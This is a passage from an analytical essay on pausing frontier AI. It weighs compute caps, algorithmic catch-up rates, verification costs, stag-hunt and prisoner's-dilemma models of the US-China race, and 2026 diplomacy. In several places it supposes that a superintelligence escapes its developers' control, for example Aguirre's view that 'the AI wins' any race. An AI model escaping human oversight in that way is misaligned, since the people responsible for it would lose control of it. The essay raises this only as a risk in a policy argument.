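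Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, and the agreement does not rely on self-reporting by chips. Governments would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and their intelligence services. If a country violated the agreement openly, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then escalate. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving existing chips in place shortens the time such a country would need. If governments had dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

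Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, which Aguirre's caps do not. Countries would ban work that advances general AI or undermines verification, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Training runs between the two thresholds could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm in one of them would be evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on compute cannot last while algorithms improve.

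### How quickly better algorithms erode a cap

Carlsmith quotes an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Suppose the leading developer pauses completely while a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute keeps improving its algorithms at that rate. The rival would catch up after 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months. A rival with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need 6.6 halvings, or about 53 months.

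| Assumed rate | Gain per year | Catch-up with 10% of the compute | Catch-up with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, fast end (5 months) | 5.3-fold | 17 months | 33 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate (8 months) | 2.8-fold | 27 months | 53 months |
| Aguirre's figure (about 9 months) | 2.5-fold | 30 months | 60 months |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end (14 months) | 1.8-fold | 47 months | 93 months |

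Aguirre's figure for how fast the compute needed for a given result falls comes from image recognition. He writes that a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long" if the most capable systems improved as fast. At that rate, a result that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 FLOP, his reporting threshold, in five years. According to the study he cites, hardware with the same performance also gets about 30% cheaper each year. If both trends held, matching the result of a $1 billion training run would cost about $1.7 million in five years.

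Averages also hide sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. If a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute made a discovery of that size, it would be about four months from catching up. Scher and colleagues worry about such jumps because they might come with little warning, whereas with steady progress people could at least see that an agreement was becoming unstable.

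The cap is already less restrictive than when Aguirre proposed it. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, each FLOP would have become about six times as productive between March 2025 and December 2026. To permit only what 10^27 FLOP could do in March 2025, the cap would now have to be about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether developers have passed 10^27 FLOP, because developers publish little about their largest training runs. Scher and colleagues had confident estimates of training compute for only some of the notable recent models. If a developer has passed 10^27 FLOP, imposing the cap would mean withdrawing or exempting an existing model.

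### Lowering the cap and slowing the research

Aguirre replies that governments can lower the cap. To cancel out the historical rate of progress, they would have to halve it every 8 months, and it would reach GPT-4's training compute in a little under four years. The smallest cluster able to train a forbidden model in 116 days would shrink from 100,000 H100s today to 1,000 in about four and a half years and 16 in about eight and a half, at which point governments would have to inspect small offices. Aguirre's cap also covers the outputs of finished models, so each reduction could take a product off the market, and the product's owner would lobby against the change.

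Algorithms might improve more slowly under a cap, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Carlsmith expects a pause to slow progress if it reduces work on AI and the compute available for experiments. But he notes that algorithms could improve faster than they have so far once AI systems do the research themselves. A cap might hold back more capable systems that can do this research, but models already in use could still help a secret project get more from its chips.

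Scher and colleagues say that once AI can do much of AI research, governments will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Their agreement focuses on training, whereas Aguirre would cap the compute used for both.

An agreement could help secret projects. To get permission to build a more capable system, a country has to show an international agency that the system is safe, and the evidence may reveal the country's best algorithms. Carlsmith fears that inspectors loyal to a rival would pass these on. Aguirre's treaty has the same weakness, since members can raise the limits only after examining a developer's safety guarantees.

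Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident that nobody would build potentially world-ending AI "at least for a few years", and perhaps for considerably longer. He expects the coalition to tighten its limits as algorithms improve. He calls the difficulty of restricting algorithms serious and potentially fatal for pauses that last decades. A rival with 1% of the leader's compute needs about three to eight years to catch up, which also suggests that caps would last years rather than decades. How long they last depends heavily on how few chips escape monitoring. Some of Aguirre's goals for that time, such as a much deeper scientific understanding of AI, could easily take longer than a few years.

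### The cost of policing research

Governments could extend that period by policing algorithms directly, as Scher and colleagues propose. This would be harder than policing data centers, which need expensive equipment and a lot of electricity, because researchers can work on algorithms in an ordinary office with whatever chips have escaped monitoring. Carlsmith compares the problem to enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective means of verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge weapons program for years while the convention was in force. He thinks that being highly confident no one was doing secret research would require surveillance that is "extremely scary in itself", and much scarier than monitoring chips.

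Aguirre's scheme is milder, but he still expects it to provoke objections about privacy and surveillance. He admits that within a country it "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", because the government would have so much control over how people use computing power. He prefers this to a merger between governments and the leading AI companies, which would give the state the most powerful software itself.

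Carlsmith worries more about international enforcement. A national regulator can approve aircraft without building any, but no such neutral body exists above the great powers. The states that enforce a limit may end up controlling whatever AI they allow, especially if one country or coalition enforces the limit through military dominance. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. Scher and colleagues reply that unrestricted development is the greater danger to freedom, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

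They also expect surveillance of research to stay narrow, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments could interview those people and protect whistleblowers among them. But as AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, and inspectors will have fewer to interview.

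## The objection that giving up AGI hands the lead to rivals

A secret AGI project would matter most if it gave one country power over all the others. A rival that openly refuses to stop raises the same fear. If the United States settles for Tool AI while China builds AGI, China may end up with faster science, a larger economy and an army that nobody can resist.

Carlsmith raises this objection to capability restraint in general. Democracies currently lead, so restraint would tend to reduce or eliminate their lead. Democratic governments might regulate their own companies while authoritarian governments do not, or an international slowdown might give countries that are behind time to catch up. In the extreme case, an authoritarian government could use AI to gain permanent military and economic dominance.

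Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. Some may consider permanent dictatorship far less bad than extinction. Others may doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence, in which case it hardly matters who builds it. He thinks neither reason justifies ignoring the problem, though he doesn't try to weigh dictatorship against extinction.

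### How safety approval could expose secrets

The leader could also lose its advantage through the agreement's safety checks, since inspectors may pass on the methods they see when they review a new model. Companies can trust a neutral domestic regulator to keep such secrets, but the US government could not trust an international agency in the same way if some of its staff came from China or secretly worked for the Chinese government.

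The leader could avoid the suspicion by sharing everything, but it would then give up its lead in algorithms and be worse off if the agreement later collapsed. The agency could instead refuse to approve anything new, but then there would be no way to end the pause. Carlsmith mentions AI-assisted checks and more neutral evaluators as possible compromises, without claiming that either would work.

Aguirre's plan mostly postpones the problem until a country asks to raise the cap. Below the cap, an American company would show its methods to its own government, and the international agency would mainly receive figures on compute. Aguirre says, though, that international agencies might also review safety cases.

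### A coalition of democracies

Instead of stopping, democracies could try to win the race and set the rules afterwards. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed this in 2024 as an "entente" strategy. In the passage Carlsmith quotes, a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and hold back its adversaries. It would "use AI to achieve robust military superiority (the stick)" and share the benefits of AI with countries that support the coalition. Amodei hopes non-democracies would eventually join voluntarily.

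Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested something similar that year. He argued that once the United States was clearly going to win, its rivals would see that "their only option is to come to the table" and would accept safety rules in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference.

Both proposals predate Aguirre's essay, and Amodei's was not mainly about safety. But a coalition far enough ahead could slow down and use the time to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It could do this only for as long as its lead lasted. The strategy would also rely on the kind of military dominance that worries Carlsmith even when democracies hold it.

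### Aguirre's reply that the AI wins

Aguirre thinks a race to AGI can end in four ways: the racers stop, by agreement or because someone forces them to; one wins and stops the others; they destroy one another's ability to continue; or several reach superintelligence at about the same time.

The entente strategy requires one side to build AGI first and then prevent everyone else from building it. Its rivals would foresee this. A nuclear-armed government that expected to lose its power would have a strong reason to steal or destroy the system. It might begin by sabotaging training runs or chip factories. Carlsmith notes that Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) hope the threat of sabotage would restrain everybody, but he thinks such a standoff would be dangerously unstable.

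If nobody stops and nobody attacks, Aguirre expects that developers will rush and lose control of what they build. An American race with China would then determine only "which nation superintelligence gets first". The Chinese Communist Party would lose control of China just as the US government would lose control of the United States, so each has a selfish reason to stop. Aguirre compares this to the late Cold War, when both superpowers realized that nuclear winter would make even an unanswered attack disastrous for the attacker, and then made major arms reductions.

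The reply depends on governments agreeing with Aguirre about whether AGI can be controlled. A government that trusts its engineers to keep AGI obedient will still want to win the race. The superpowers had also seen what nuclear weapons do to a city, but nobody has seen a superintelligence escape. Aguirre expects that changing people's minds will probably take intense advocacy or a serious disaster caused by AI.

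### The race as a game

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other side does. Carlsmith thinks the race may be less hopeless than that. In his example, a country believes the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%.

He puts no numbers on what survival is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that the country values a world order it leads at 1, a shared one at 0.7, one led by its rival at 0.4, and extinction at 0, and that if both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The country's expected values are then as follows.

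| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Country rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | (0.50 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.33 |

The country should hold back if its rival does, because 0.63 is more than 0.50, and rush if its rival rushes. If the rival sees its own position the same way, both holding back and both rushing are stable outcomes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. Carlsmith warns that a country which assumes its rival will defect can bring about the race it fears. He does not claim that the real incentives favor slowing down.

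With these values, mutual restraint has only a modest advantage. A country that values the shared order at less than 5/9 of its own should rush even if it fully trusts its rival, since 0.9 × 5/9 is 0.50, the value of rushing. Restraint also has to make AI much safer. If it lowered the risk only to 30%, it would be worth 0.49.

The rival might also cheat by secretly building superintelligence, in which case the country that held back gets 0.16. If the probability of cheating is p, holding back is worth 0.63 − 0.47p, which falls below 0.50 once p exceeds about 28%. This assumes the country would certainly win if it rushed. If a cheating rival had an even chance of winning that race, the threshold would rise to about 43%. Restraint could therefore be worthwhile even if inspections missed some cheating.

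The risks of two hasty projects might also add up, because one side's safety work could fail even if the other's succeeded. If a race raised the risk of extinction to 80%, rushing against a rushing rival would be worth only 0.14. The country would then do better to hold back whether or not its rival rushed.

The same numbers can be used to compare restraint with Amodei's strategy. Winning alone is worth more than 0.63 if the winner can reduce its own risk below 37%. A supporter of the entente could accept Carlsmith's reasoning and still prefer to race, provided a large lead would allow enough time for safety work.

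### A government that does not believe in the risk

Both players in this game take extinction seriously, but a real government may not. If a government thinks the risk is zero and its rival holds back, rushing is worth 1 to it and holding back is worth 0.7. If the rival rushes, an even race is worth 0.7 and holding back is worth 0.4. The government therefore rushes in either case. It would gain nothing from an agreement, because mutual restraint and an even race are both worth 0.7, and restraint delays the benefits.

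Suppose instead that both governments have milder doubts and put the risk at 20%, whoever builds superintelligence. For each of them, rushing alone is worth 0.8, an even race is worth 0.56, and mutual restraint is worth at most 0.7, even if it removes the risk completely. Both would prefer an agreement to a race, but each would be tempted to break it. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement would need enforcement, not just trust.

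The game also leaves out companies, other countries and war. Each government in it chooses only once, though in reality it could slow down a little, watch its rival and decide again.

### The conditional pause, chips and defense

Under Aguirre's plan, the United States would pause its largest training runs first, and could resume them if other countries refused to follow. Meanwhile, companies could keep using existing models and training smaller ones. The United States would lose some of its lead, but it could limit the loss by ending the pause early.

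The threat works only if other countries believe the United States would carry it out. On the illustrative numbers it would, because when a rival rushes, rushing too has an expected value of 0.33, compared with 0.16 for holding back. The threat is less credible if, as Aguirre believes, the AI wins any race. If the risk were 90% no matter who built superintelligence, joining the race would raise the expected value only from 0.04 to 0.07. An American government that agreed with Aguirre would therefore have little to gain by resuming.

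Countries outside the treaty would lose access to high-end chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips as it tried to build its own, and that it was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, this pressure could last for years, although smuggling and rented computing power weaken it. But China is supposed to be a founding member of the treaty. Aguirre writes that at least China and the United States must each decide independently not to build superintelligence. He admits that the world has a poor record of stopping major powers from developing technology they strongly want.

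He also denies that giving up AGI would weaken national defense. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Aguirre thinks such a program would hardly speed up American work, because investment is already high, but would prompt China to start its own. He would rather have an "Apollo project" for secure and trustworthy AI. It would develop the security features for chips and ways to prove mathematically that a system has, for example, a working off-switch. It would also fund scientific research and use AI to rewrite existing software in a verifiably secure form.

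Secure software would help against hackers from any country, but Bessent calls the American technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. Aguirre's project would do much less against a rival whose obedient AGI designed new weapons or ran a far larger economy. In that case, he relies on the rival losing control of its AGI or agreeing not to build it.

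### Washington, Beijing and the companies in late 2026

The best models with freely downloadable weights are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by some months. A year-long American pause could easily erase that lead if China did not join.

The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to hold new AI safety talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials argue these talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S.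 And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), says "AI". The two sides also agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents.

Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. But President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Straits Times report reposted by ChinaTechNews. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

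The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This restricts AI's autonomy, as Aguirre wants, but only in military use. None of these agreements limits how capable a model either country may build, and the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips in the same week. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, judge that neither country is ready to slow down, but that the two still have plenty to discuss.

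American companies also face a legal obstacle. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders illegally colluded by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. A law that set the same cap for every company would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with each other. Carlsmith is also more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements.

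Support for stopping extends well beyond Aguirre. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. It has 134,015 signatories, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The signatures do not bind any government, but they may make it easier for one to act. In September 2026, several heads of state jointly called for control of frontier AI models.

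### The cost of waiting

Even a perfectly enforced pause would delay whatever good a safe superintelligence could do. In an analysis that Carlsmith discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive today and assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly extend and improve their lives. With each year of delay, more of them die before it arrives. Bostrom concludes that once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe, a pause of a few years at most is worthwhile. This holds even if the initial risk from superintelligence is 99%, because the conclusion depends on how quickly delay reduces that risk.

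About 60 million people die each year out of roughly 8 billion, or 0.75%. If safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay benefits people alive today when it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom uses an annual death risk of 2.5%, based on people having 40 years left to live on average. Carlsmith thinks this is too high, though he has not fully worked out why the two estimates differ. The lower figure seems more suitable for a short delay, since most people alive today will not die for decades.

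Carlsmith also gives great weight to future generations. For civilization as a whole, he assumes a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points a year. From both calculations, he puts the threshold between 0.1 and 1 point a year, and he expects safety research to reduce risk much faster than that for several years, though maybe not for decades. In his game, restraint lowers the risk from 50% to 10%. That reduction averages 4 points a year if spread over 10 years, but 1 point a year, the top of his range, if spread over 40.

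The threshold can move during the pause because new biological weapons would make waiting more dangerous, while tools that cure diseases or prevent pandemics would make it less harmful. Aguirre would keep developing such tools, which supports his proposal.

Aguirre argues that waiting keeps the option of AGI open, and that "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". That is roughly true of a short delay, but at current death rates about 600 million people would die during a ten-year delay. A long wait also becomes harder to justify as AI gets safer. If the remaining risk were 1% and falling by 0.05 percentage points a year, waiting for the provable guarantees Aguirre has in mind would do more harm than it prevented on either of Carlsmith's estimates. Carlsmith sees Tool AI as a stage on the way to safe superintelligence, and thinks giving up its main benefits forever could itself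 be a catastrophe.
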